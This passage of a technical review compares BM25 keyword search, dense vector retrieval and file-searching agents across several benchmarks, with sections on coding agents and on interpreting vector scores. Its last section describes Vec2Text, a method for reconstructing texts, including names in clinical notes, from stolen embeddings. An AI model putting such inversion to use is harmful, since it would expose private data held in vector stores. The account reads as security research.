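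BM25 and dense retrieval with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B searched the same passages of up to 1,200 tokens. Each passed its best five to Qwen3.6-27B, which wrote the answer. A third system, a file agent, used the same language model but no index. It could list folders, look up an exact string and read the start of a file, with up to 80 model calls per question. A language model judged every answer. An answer that disagreed with the reference scored 0, and any other scored the percentage of required facts it contained.

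| Documents | BM25 | Dense retrieval | File agent | BM25's lead over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 77.4 | 16.6 |
| 6,980 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 69.9 | 19.1 |
| 42,587 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 20.5 |
| 131,876 | 55.2 | 36.0 | 50.9 | 19.2 |
| 511,959 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 20.6 |

In this study, BM25 overtakes the file agent once the collection reaches around 7,000 documents. The agent's string search returns up to 30 matching files without ranking them, a limitation that also held back the file-searching agent in Yang and colleagues' tests. With the full collection, the agent found at least one needed document for 39.0% of a sample of 150 questions, compared with 71.6% for BM25. It also ran out of calls on 31% of all the questions. Its performance recovered when it was given BM25 as a search tool.

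Dense retrieval was already 16.6 points behind BM25 at 1,144 documents, and the gap widened by only four more points as the collection grew. Collection size therefore doesn't explain most of the gap. *SAG2* (2026) reran BM25 on the same collections and got almost the same curve, falling from 74.4 to 50.2, but it took the dense results from Wang and colleagues.

### How far to trust the result

Wang and colleagues chose a small encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which scored lower in Velev's tests than the even smaller EmbeddingGemma. But a larger model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, lost to BM25 on the same documents. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the collection, tested this model with 3,072 numbers per vector, retrieving ten documents per question from the full collection. Vector search led to 51.4% correct answers and 46.0% recall, compared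 with 68.8% and 68.4% for BM25. The OpenAI model dates from 2024, and neither study tried the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder or any encoder released in 2026.

Retrieving only five passages may be too few for a method that ranks the right one just below fifth. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with ten passages on about 150 questions. BM25 scored 83.0 and dense retrieval 70.0 with 1,144 documents, and they scored 81.9 and 66.5 with 2,254. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the test on larger collections, but Sun and colleagues found a similar gap when they retrieved ten documents from the full-size collection. Passage length remains untested. A passage of 1,200 tokens can cover several subjects, which a single vector has to combine.

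A language model wrote the questions after reading the documents, so they may reuse the documents' words, as SQuAD's questions did. When Wang and colleagues reworded about 150 of them, BM25 scored 63.9 and dense retrieval 51.8 on the smallest collection. This 12-point lead was smaller than the 16.6 points on the full set of original questions, though the two samples differ. BM25 also led, with 44.8% correct answers against 32.8%, on 125 questions that Sun and colleagues had included with roundabout wording and few shared keywords, which ought to favour dense retrieval.

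Sun and colleagues compared their collection, which represents an invented company, with documents from their own company, Onyx. In both, a document had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with its ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.69 in *BrowseComp-Plus*, so both are full of near-duplicates that a vector search can confuse. Documents on different topics were more alike in the invented company (0.50) than at Onyx (0.36), which could make the search harder than it would be at Onyx. A single technology company is also a narrow basis for advice to hospitals or law firms.

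Wang and colleagues chose candidate distractors from BM25's first ten results on the full collection, and from its first 200 after reordering them by vector similarity. A language model then kept those that were on topic but wrong. This method could hardly have favoured BM25 on the small collections, because the distractors included documents that BM25 tends to rank high. It may have made BM25's decline look gentler, since many of the wrong documents that BM25 ranks highest were present from the start, while more of those that dense retrieval ranks highest were added as the collection grew. In a check on 90 questions, a direct vector search found only 57 of 431 confirmed distractors and turned up 215 others. The choice of distractors doesn't affect the comparison at 511,959 documents, because that is the full collection.

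The answering model ran once per question at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness. Sampling error from the choice of questions is about three points either way for BM25 on the smallest collection, and a second judge agreed with 96.2% of the verdicts. A 20-point lead is too large to be the result of sampling error or disagreement between judges.

BM25's lead on this collection is therefore real, and at least one larger encoder has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models are trained on web pages and forums, which contain few of a company's project names, abbreviations and ticket formats. BM25 can match a project name without being trained on it.

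### Why more texts hurt a vector search

Every added text is another chance for something irrelevant to score higher than the right passage. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, put this as a formula. If each of m irrelevant texts independently has a probability p of outscoring the right one, the probability that at least one does is

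1 − (1 − p)^m

If each irrelevant text has a one-in-a-million chance, p, of outranking the right passage, that passage loses first place in 1% of searches among 10,000 texts and in 63% among a million. The formula holds for any search method, but p and how it depends on the text differ between methods. In BM25, an irrelevant text that shares no word with the query scores zero and can't displace anything. In vector search, every text has a position, and any of them may happen to lie near the query.

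Reimers and Gurevych tested how index size affects retrieval by adding up to 100 million random strings of letters to an index of the right passages for MS MARCO's questions. BM25 never ranked a string above the right passage. Their best dense model did so for 2.1% of questions with 100,000 strings and 7.0% with 100 million. DPR, which encodes a passage together with its title, made this kind of error more often. With 100 million random paragraphs under real Wikipedia titles, it ranked at least one above the right passage for 12.1% of questions.

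Real encoders crowd their vectors into a small part of the space, and the error rates were far higher than the formula predicts for evenly spread vectors. With an even spread, adding dimensions would make such errors extremely rare.

The more realistic experiment added real passages, growing the collection from the right passages for 6,980 questions to all 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO. The table gives mean reciprocal rank, counting only the first ten results. Hard negatives are misleading passages found by keyword search, like those used to train DPR.

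| Passages | BM25 | Dense, no hard negatives (768 numbers) | Dense, hard negatives (768 numbers) | Dense, hard negatives (128 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| 100,000 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 77.9 |
| 1 million | 40.1 | 42.2 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| 8.8 million | 17.6 | 17.3 | 28.6 | 27.3 |

When trained without hard negatives, the dense model led BM25 by nine points on the small index but fell just behind it on the full one. Adding hard negatives to training gave it an 11-point lead on the full index. Cutting the vectors to a sixth of their length lowered its score by little more than one point. Training therefore mattered much more than vector length, which fits the finding that the dimension theorems rarely set the practical limit. Some of the fall in every column is an artefact, because MS MARCO usually marks only one passage per question as correct and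 the added passages include other good answers.

Later tests disagree about which method loses more:

- *As We May Search* (2026) used 200 MS MARCO questions. The dense score fell only from 99.0 to 91.0 as the collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 texts, and BM25 trailed it.
- In *Aethel* (2026), which covers financial documents, dense retrieval found a right passage in its first five results for 84% of questions among 100 passages but only 45% among 4,123. BM25 went from 80% to 70%. With 20 questions, each one moves the result by five points.
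- The builders of *BrowseComp-Plus* enlarged their collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million. BM25's results improved, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. The embedding models' results fell, and the accuracy of one agent that used Qwen3-Embedding-8B dropped from 10.4% to 7.1%.

Dense retrieval keeps its lead over keyword search on MS MARCO, the kind of text many encoders were trained on, but does relatively worse on unfamiliar collections. Growth probably makes an existing weakness in the encoder matter more. An encoder that can only distinguish documents about bridges from documents about films can find the right one when only one is about bridges, but not when 500 are. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) describes the same effect with the embedding model BGE-M3. As the collection grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, the share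 of the first ten results that came from the right documents fell from 76% to 28%, although the right documents stayed in the index.

### A weak encoder or a weak method

BM25's lead on company documents could mean that today's encoders have learned the wrong things, or that ranking by a single vector doesn't suit such collections. *FormBench* (2026) comes closest to separating the two explanations. It tests embedding models on patents for chemical formulations as the collection grows from about 23,000 to 749,000 passages.

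| Model | Score, 23,000 passages | Score, 749,000 passages | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 49.7 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3 embedding, as released | 51.8 | 28.5 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3 embedding, trained further on the task | 74.6 | 51.2 | 23.4 |

Further training nearly doubled the Qwen3 model's score on the large collection, which suggests that its encoder was weak. Training raised scores across collection sizes, but the original and trained models lost the same number of points as the collection grew. *FormBench* describes the trained model as declining more slowly because it lost 31% of its score instead of 45%. Wang and colleagues' BM25 also lost 24 points as its collection grew, so much of the decline may come from searching among more texts.

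A decisive experiment would repeat this on the company documents and add BM25. It would keep Wang and colleagues' nested collections and answering model, use exact vector search, and record both whether the needed passages appear among the first 5, 10 and 50 results and whether the answer is right. People who know the company but haven't seen the source documents would write the questions. BM25 would be run once with the question and once with a query written by a language model.

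One comparison would then use Qwen3 encoders with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A second would train each of them on questions about half of the company's projects and test it on the other half, whose code names it has never seen. A third would train the same network to produce either one vector per passage or one per token.

If a larger or better-trained encoder reaches BM25's curve on the unseen projects, the encoder was the problem. If training helps only on the projects it covered, dense retrieval would need new training whenever the company starts a project, a practical weakness even if the vectors are capable. If the version with one vector per token catches up and the single-vector version doesn't, the problem is compressing a passage into one vector. Sciavolino and colleagues' birthplace test gives some reason to expect the first result, since DPR learned to match names it hadn't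 seen. But DPR also lost 17 points on ordinary web questions, so the trained encoders are worth checking on those too.

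## Whether the choice matters to an agent that searches repeatedly

Most of the systems compared so far searched once per question, so they had no chance to find what that search missed. A search agent can read the results and search again. If "Tarnford bridge collapse" returns only documents about the stone bridge at Orley, the agent can search for "Tarnford" alone, read that the town had a river crossing, and search for the crossing.

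Repeated searching can make the choice of method matter less, but only to the extent that attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose one method finds the needed passage in 40% of searches and another in 60%. Over five independent attempts, an agent would find the passage 92% of the time with the weaker method and 99% with the stronger one, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 7. Real attempts aren't independent. An encoder that wasn't trained on a project's code name will probably produce a poor vector for every query that contains it, and a model may leave the word "crossing" out of every keyword query it writes. Experiments with agents have produced opposite results about which method is better, in large part because they set up their searches differently.

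### Dense retrieval's lead on BrowseComp-Plus

The best-known result in favour of vectors comes from *BrowseComp-Plus*, which takes its questions from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 that OpenAI published to test web browsing. Each question describes its answer through several clues. To build a fixed collection of documents, the researchers had OpenAI's o3 model find web pages that supported each clue, and 14 students spent over 400 hours checking and correcting its work. The researchers kept 830 questions. GPT-4o then split each one into about seven simpler questions, and the researchers added the pages that Google returned for these as misleading documents, bringing the collection to 100,195 documents. When GPT-4.1 received all the supporting documents for a question, it answered 93.5% correctly, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding them.

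The large lead in recall mentioned earlier (14.5% against 1.2% in the first five results) came from using the whole question as the query. This puts BM25 at a disadvantage, because the questions average about 130 tokens and contain many incidental words. Agents write their own, shorter queries. The table shows how often six agents answered correctly when they saw the first 512 tokens of five documents after each search.

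| Agent | Searches per question, BM25 | Correct, BM25 (%) | Correct, Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.9 | 3.5 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.4 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.2 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.5 | 28.7 | 42.9 |
| o3 | 25.9 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5 | 23.2 | 55.9 | 70.1 |

Repeated searching narrowed the gap in recall between dense retrieval and keyword search. When the whole question was used as a single query, dense retrieval's recall in the first 100 results was 43 points higher. Across all of GPT-5's searches, which together returned about as many results, it was 17 points higher (79.0% against 61.7%).

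The gap in correct answers stayed about the same. The clearest evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b, which at its lowest reasoning setting searched about twice per question and answered 9.5% of questions correctly with BM25 and 24.9% with vector search. At its highest setting, it searched about 19 times per question and answered 28.7% and 42.9% correctly. Vector search therefore led by about 15 points at the lowest setting and 14 at the highest.

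### BM25 on passages

The BM25 in these tests searched whole documents with the weak length correction that Meng and colleagues later improved. A cruder fix, indexing only the first 512 tokens of each document, worked equally well and raised their agent's accuracy from 25.9% to 51.3%.

The researchers also split the collection into 2.8 million passages of at most 250 words and compared several search methods on them. The agents were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In the table's document columns, the agents could also open a whole document, and BM25 kept its original settings.

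| Search method | gpt-oss-20b, passages (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash, passages (%) | gpt-oss-20b, documents (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash, documents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.2 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| SPLADE (learned sparse) | 51.6 | 46.6 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
| ColBERT (multi-vector) | 52.1 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 41.7 | 35.7 | 45.5 | 45.6 |

On passages, BM25 beat the single-vector encoder by 15 points with one agent and 9 with the other. But with GLM-4.7-Flash, SPLADE and ColBERT were two points ahead of BM25 on passages, and every neural method did better on documents than BM25 did on passages. SPLADE and ColBERT, which keep some word-by-word matching, beat Qwen3-Embedding-8B in every column, although their networks are a small fraction of its size.

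Meng and colleagues attribute BM25's strength to the way agents write queries. Both models were trained to use web search, and they write their queries in that style. When looking for a football match, for example, gpt-oss-20b searched for `"90+7" attendance 61700`, with the added minutes in quotation marks. An encoder trained on full questions has seen little text of this kind. Such queries can also mislead a reranker. In the query `"section 4.1" radiation protein 2010`, "radiation" and "protein" were separate search terms, but the reranker Rank1 read them as one concept and gave an irrelevant passage a score of 0.999 out of 1.

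Rewriting the queries as questions using the agent's reasoning closes only about a quarter of the gap between the encoder and BM25. Without the reasoning, rewriting didn't help. Training closes more of the gap. An encoder that *AgentIR* fine-tuned on agents' queries gained about ten points even before it received the reasoning.

Adding a reranker helped every method. A 3-billion-parameter model that reordered the first 50 passages raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy with BM25 from 57.2% to 68.9%, close to what GPT-5 had reached with vector search over documents. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.9%, still slightly below BM25 without a reranker.

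### Searching scientific papers

BM25 also did best in *SAGE*, by Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), which tests agents on 1,200 questions that they answer by searching about 200,000 scientific papers in four fields. Half of the questions ask for one particular paper, which they describe by its publication details, something in a figure or table, and the references it shares with another paper. The other half ask for background reading on a research problem, with 10 to 18 right answers each on average. The agent was DR Tulu, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which could search up to ten times. The table shows how often it found the particular paper, and its recall on the background questions, where the most relevant papers count double.

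| Search method | One paper, 5 results per search (%) | One paper, 10 results (%) | Background, 5 results (%) | Background, 10 results (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 75.8 | 81.2 | 25.5 | 30.7 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B | 46.9 | 63.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 |
| ReasonIR | 38.7 | 49.3 | 17.3 | 26.2 |

Hu and colleagues also point to the agent's keyword queries, and give an example of how an early mistake can grow. The agent was looking for a paper that used physics-informed heuristics. ReasonIR returned papers with "physics-informed" in the title, the agent's next queries stressed the phrase more, and the results drifted further from the target. BM25's results stayed closer to the other words in the query.

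Query style can't be the whole explanation, though. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with Search-R1, an agent that writes its queries as ordinary questions and searched only about 1.2 times per test question. BM25 found the target paper for 35.0% of the test questions, and gte-Qwen2-7B found it for 17.5%.

*SAGE* explains its conflict with *BrowseComp-Plus* mainly by document length. By its count, the papers average 13,376 tokens, twice as many as the web documents in *BrowseComp-Plus*. There, Qwen3-Embedding-8B encoded only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 indexed all of it. For 86.5% of the questions, the first 512 tokens of at least one key document contain the answer. Cutting the documents short therefore removed mostly noise, and only the encoder benefited. BM25's accuracy jumped when Meng and colleagues indexed only the first 512 tokens, which supports this explanation.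 In *SAGE*, the encoders read up to 32,000 tokens and had to fit a whole paper into one vector.

The questions probably help BM25 too, because they quote the titles of shared references, which appear word for word in the right paper's reference list. Removing this part of the questions reduced BM25's accuracy more than removing either the publication details or the figures. A researcher who remembers a paper's topic but not its citations would not quote these titles. On the background questions, which are closer to ordinary literature searches, BM25 and gte-Qwen2-7B performed about equally well.

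### Text matching in chat histories

In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC gave agents 116 questions about chat histories, such as what a user had said about a preference or when something had happened. Each question came with a history of 39 to 66 conversations. The agent could search it either by matching patterns, as the command-line program grep does, with results ordered by the number of matches, or by vectors with a reranker.

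They also varied the program that runs the model and passes it the search results, using their own program, Chronos, and the command-line agents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell. In addition, they varied whether the results went straight into the model's context or into a file that the model had to open. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and program | Vectors, shown directly | Matching, shown directly | Vectors, in files | Matching, in files |
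|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Chronos | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4, Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chronos | 82.8 | 91.4 | 76.7 | 79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 62.9 | 86.2 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |
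| GPT-5.4, Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 75.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 67.2 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |

Text matching scored higher than vector search in all ten pairings, by 2 to 23 points, when the model saw the results directly, but vector search scored higher in five of the ten when the results went into files. With text matching, GPT-5.4 in Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% after this change, although the search was the same. Sen and colleagues think some agents are unreliable at the extra steps of finding and reading the file.

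The Chronos rows may not test text matching alone. Sen and colleagues write that Chronos gives the agent the 15 best vector results before its first search, and they mention no exception for the runs that allowed only text matching. If there was none, those runs combined one vector search with later pattern searches. As far as the description goes, the five rows for the companies' own programs don't have this problem, and text matching won all five when the model saw the results directly.

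The second experiment in the same paper, which varies how much irrelevant conversation surrounds the answer, gives a larger reason for doubt. With the full history, its results should match the first two columns of the table, but they don't. In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scores 94.0% with text matching, compared with 76.7% in the first, and vectors lead in five of the nine pairings. Sen and colleagues don't explain the difference. With 116 questions, the margin of error at 80% accuracy is about seven points either way, too small to explain a 17-point change.

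The test also suits exact matching. Sen and colleagues point out that the answers are often dates, counts and personal facts that appear word for word in the chat, and they expect vector search to do better where the evidence rarely appears that way. The chat histories are small too, so a pattern search returns few enough matches for a model to read.

### Agents that read the files themselves

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the documents of *BrowseComp-Plus* as files instead of a search engine. The agent could run shell commands to list the files, match patterns, chain searches and read the lines around a match. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, it answered 80.0% of the 830 questions correctly. An agent with the same model and Qwen3-Embedding-8B for retrieval answered 69.0% correctly. The agent with files was also cheaper, at about $1.22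 per question against $1.73.

The improvement came mostly from what the agent did after finding a document. The file-reading agent answered 176 questions that the vector agent got wrong, and the vector agent answered 76 that the file-reading agent got wrong. For 142 of the 176, the vector agent's searches had returned at least one document containing the answer, and for 59 they had returned every document containing it. In a smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions, the agent with shell commands found only 28% of the answer documents but answered 73% of the questions correctly, while the vector agent found 57% of the documents and answered 45% of the questions correctly.

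The experiment is weaker evidence against vectors than it first appears. The vector agent followed the benchmark's official set-up, in which results normally show only the first 512 tokens of each document. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy with vector search rose from 35.4% to 43.6% when it could open whole documents. Some of the 11-point gain in the larger test may come from reading more text and from Claude Code's better handling of long tasks. Testing an agent that can both run vector searches and search inside the documents it finds would separate the two explanations.

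Limiting the agent to pattern matching and file reading lowered its accuracy on the 100 questions from 73% to 61%. That was still 16 points above the vector agent, and at a lower cost, so elaborate shell commands account for only part of the advantage.

The method doesn't scale well. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and tool calls per question rose from 39 to 87. At 400,000 documents, the agent made 122 calls per question and answered 37.5% correctly. Wang and colleagues' file agent, which had simpler tools and a weaker model, lost its lead over BM25 at only about 7,000 documents. The collection size at which an agent needs an index evidently depends on the agent.

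### The cost of searching again

Repeated searching can make up for a weak encoder, but it is expensive. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia measured both effects in a different paper also called *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. Their agent can call a dense retriever any number of times before it returns a ranked list of texts. They tested it on BRIGHT and on ViDoRe v3, a set of company documents in six languages. The table compares a strong and a weak embedding model, first with one search and then with gpt-oss-120b running the searches. Scores measure ranking quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

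| Test | Strong encoder, one search | Weak encoder, one search | Strong encoder, agent | Weak encoder, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViDoRe v3 | 64.4 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 62.4 |
| BRIGHT | 38.3 | 19.6 | 41.3 | 33.9 |

The agent cut the difference between the encoders from 8.5 points to 4.0 on ViDoRe v3 and from 18.7 to 7.4 on BRIGHT, an average reduction of 57%. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with Claude Opus 4.5 added 9.5 points on BRIGHT, more than the remaining difference between the encoders. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues didn't test keyword search, so their results are evidence that encoder quality matters less with an agent, not that vectors are unnecessary.

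On average, the agent took 107 seconds per query on ViDoRe v3, while a single search took 0.67 seconds. It also read 764,000 tokens per query, probably mostly because the model processes all the earlier results again at every step. Differences of milliseconds between indexes therefore barely affect the total time. A search method saves an agent money mainly by requiring fewer searches or returning shorter results.

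Even a strong model can search too much. In tests by Meng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 with vector search averaged 74 searches per question and found 75% of the relevant documents, but it answered only 45% of the questions correctly. It reached the 100-step limit on 354 of the 830 questions, and those 354 all counted as wrong.

### What Claude Code and Cursor use

Search agents are already most widely used in programming, where two leading products have made different choices. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* describes an agent that moves through folders, reads files, finds exact text with grep and follows references between files, without an index of the code. Claude Code once used retrieval with a local vector database. AI Engineer (2026) reproduces a reply in which Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, describes the change from that database to letting the model search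 for itself.

According to Cursor's developer, the code editor's built-in agent uses grep when it knows a name, such as PaymentFailedError, and vector search when it doesn't. For example, a vector search for the code that handles authentication can find session.ts even if the word "authentication" never appears in that file. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* (2025) reports that Cursor trained its own encoder on records of agents' sessions, much as Zhou and colleagues did with their research agents.

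Heule, Jia and Jain of Cursor report that adding vector search to grep made answers to questions about code 12.5% more accurate on average, with gains from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model. These are relative improvements, so 12.5% would raise an accuracy of 60% to 67.5%. The effect on users was smaller. In a live comparison, according to ZenML, users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had vector search, and 2.6% more in large codebases. Dissatisfied follow-up requests fell by 2.2%.

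Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and Cursor had already invested in an encoder and an index, but the accounts are fairly consistent. Names in code are exact and a coding agent can follow them from file to file, so grep finds much of what it needs. Vector search adds most when there are too many files to explore.

Augment, another maker of coding agents, came to a similar view. *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent* (jxnl.co, 2025) reports that simple search tools were enough for Augment's agent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, partly because the agent tries another search when one fails. It also warns that these tools scale poorly to large codebases and work poorly on ordinary prose, and suggests adding embedding search to the agent's tools.

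### When each method does better

Keyword search has the advantage when the collection consists of short passages, the evidence contains names, numbers or titles, and the agent writes web-style queries. Most current agents write such queries, which puts encoders trained only on full questions at a disadvantage. Under these conditions, BM25 beat much larger embedding models, and LogicalRAG's keyword agent matched a hybrid one on Wikipedia.

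Vectors have the advantage when the agent knows what it wants but not which words the text uses for it, as in Cursor's authentication example. They also do better on whole documents of very different lengths if nobody tunes BM25 for those lengths, which accounts for much of their lead in *BrowseComp-Plus*. This second advantage disappears when a developer splits the documents into passages. A single vector per document is a poor choice when documents are long and their evidence is spread throughout, as in *SAGE*.

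Plain text matching without an index works for a capable agent on a collection it can explore, such as a chat history, a program or perhaps 100,000 documents. On larger collections, the number of calls grows quickly and an index becomes worth building.

The best results for dense retrieval and BM25 are close. *AgentIR*, with an encoder trained on agents' queries and reasoning, reached 66% to 68% on the *BrowseComp-Plus* questions with its two stronger agents. Meng and colleagues reached 68.9% with BM25, a reranker and the much smaller gpt-oss-20b. Neither study ran the other's best set-up, so we don't know which method would do better with the same agent, passages and reranker. The smaller agent slightly favours BM25, but *AgentIR*'s best run had no reranker, which favours dense retrieval.

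Several other choices matter about as much as the search method. Adding a reranker gained 12 points with BM25 and 14 with vectors. Moving Claude Opus 4.6 from one program to another that used the same text matching changed its accuracy by 16 points. A developer whose agent searches repeatedly could reasonably start with BM25 on passages and a reranker, then add vector search as a second tool and keep it if the agent answers more of the developer's own questions correctly.

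## Whether a search can be inspected

Every search method sometimes returns the wrong passage, and the developer then has to find out why. It helps to be able to read the query, see why a text matched it, and correct the result without making others worse. All three are fairly easy with BM25 and hard with dense retrieval, although researchers have found several ways to get information out of vectors.

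### Named and unnamed parts of a score

A BM25 query is a list of words, so anyone can read it and see what is missing. When Komeili and colleagues' model left the venue's name, Elsewhere, out of its search, a reader could see the omission in the query. The score is a sum over the query's words, so a developer can also see that the query "Tarnford bridge collapse" matched the sentence about the crossing that fell only on the word "Tarnford".

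Searchers and developers can also use the breakdown to correct the search. The searcher can add "crossing" to the query, or the developer can make the engine treat "fell" and "collapsed" as the same word. The second change would also make a search for collapsed bridges match texts about falling prices, but the developer can predict this because the change affects only queries that contain one of the two words.

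With dense retrieval, a person can usually read the text that went into the encoder but can't interpret the vector that came out. The dot product is also a sum, with one part for each position in the vectors. In the villain example, the film reviewer's sentence scored 4 and the right passage scored 3, and the reviewer's whole score came from the first number in the vectors. That would explain the result if the first number stood for something, such as films. A real score has 768 or more parts, and nobody knows what most of them mean.

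A bad result is also harder to correct in dense retrieval than in keyword search. The searcher can reword the query and see whether the result improves. The developer can add keyword search or train the encoder further, but training affects every query. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on birthplace questions, it did worse on Natural Questions.

### Turning a vector into words

DPR's encoders began as copies of BERT, which has a final component that turns a vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. DPR's training never used this component, but when Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) passed the trained model's vectors through it in *What Are You Token About?*, the most probable tokens made sense. For the question "How many judges currently serve on the Supreme court?", they included "justices" and the answer, "nine".

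They then looked at the words shared by a question and the passage that answers it. On Natural Questions, the 20 most probable tokens for the question's vector included 63% of these shared words, and the 20 for the passage's vector included 53%. Before DPR's training, the figures were 16% and 8%. DPR had therefore learned something close to keyword matching, with some related words added.

The method also helps explain failures. DPR missed the passage that gives Folkestone as Michael Jack's birthplace, and "michael" ranked low among the probable tokens for that passage. For a passage about a duet by Reba McEntire and Linda Davis, the top 20 tokens included "he", "you" and "him" but neither singer's name. Ram and colleagues call this token amnesia. Among questions that BM25 answered within its first five results, words shared by the question and the passage tended to rank much lower when DPR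 missed the passage than when it found it.

To repair the vectors, they calculated for each token a vector that makes BERT's component predict that token. They added these to the question and passage vectors, giving rare tokens more weight. On Sciavolino and colleagues' questions about names, the share for which DPR found an answer in its first 20 passages rose from 49.7% to 65.4%. For S-MPNet, a stronger encoder, the share rose from 57.6% to 68.5%, still below BM25's 71.4%. These gains support the diagnosis but don't prove it, because adding word information might help whatever caused the failures.

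The word lists don't fully explain a ranking, because each list describes one vector and the score isn't a sum over the listed words. We can't tell, for example, how much "justices" contributed to a match. Ram and colleagues tested only encoders of BERT's size and type. They expect the method to extend to encoders built from language models like Qwen3, which also have a component that predicts words.

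### Splitting the score into parts

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used DecompX to produce a score breakdown closer to BM25's. DecompX divides a vector from a BERT-type encoder into one part for each input token, so the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of query and document tokens. In one failed search, the breakdown showed that "esteban gomez" and "estevao gomes" had not matched. But a ten-token query and a 130-token passage have 1,300 pairs, and listing them doesn't identify the idea that the two texts share.

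Sparse autoencoders try to find such ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each embedding from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

embedding ≈ b + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c_M w_M

Each w is a direction, called a feature, b is a fixed vector, and most of the weights c are zero. A language model labels a feature from the texts in which its weight is highest. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (2024) trained such a network to preserve the scores between queries and documents, then edited the features to change the search results. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) used the idea to explain individual results, and *Latent Terms* (2026) argues that features taken from dense retrievers can serve as a vocabulary for BM25.

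Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, found that the features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder are often too vague to be useful. When they compared a query about Karl Marx's account of profit with a passage about employers extracting surplus value, the autoencoder explained the match with labels such as "Detailed explanations of concepts". They then added small networks that estimate, from a document's vector, the vectors that its summary, its purpose and a list of questions and answers about it would have. With these extra vectors, the features shared by the query and the passage included "Surplus value and capitalist profit".

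Removing the shared features from the document's original vector lowered its similarity to the query on all seven test sets. The average drop was larger than with an ordinary sparse autoencoder's features. Removing features that the query didn't share raised similarity overall. The features used in the explanations therefore affect the score, at least as whole groups.

These explanations still don't break down the score exactly, as BM25's sum does. In the Marx example, two of the three labels came only from the estimated vectors, which the search never used. The explanation also lists only features that the query and document share, but a query feature can add to the score through a different document feature if their directions are similar. With up to 256 active features on each side, as in *Xetrieval*, there can be 65,536 pairs of query and document features. A language model writes the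 labels, which may change with the model or the prompt.

### Recovering the text from its vector

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct whole texts from their vectors. They assumed an attacker who has a stolen vector and can run the encoder that made it. Their system, Vec2Text, uses one network to guess the text. The attacker encodes the guess, and a second network corrects it using the difference between the new vector and the stolen one. The attacker repeats this correction up to 50 times.

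| Encoder | Text | Recovered exactly (%) | Word overlap (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0 | 99 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, up to 32 tokens | 60.9 | 96 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, up to 128 tokens | 8.0 | 84 |
| GTR-base | Clinical notes, 32 tokens | 26.0 | 81 |

Without the corrections, the first network recovered none of the Wikipedia texts exactly. Vec2Text rarely recovers a text as long as a typical passage exactly, but it recovers most of the words. In the clinical notes, where invented names had replaced the real ones, it recovered 89% of full names.

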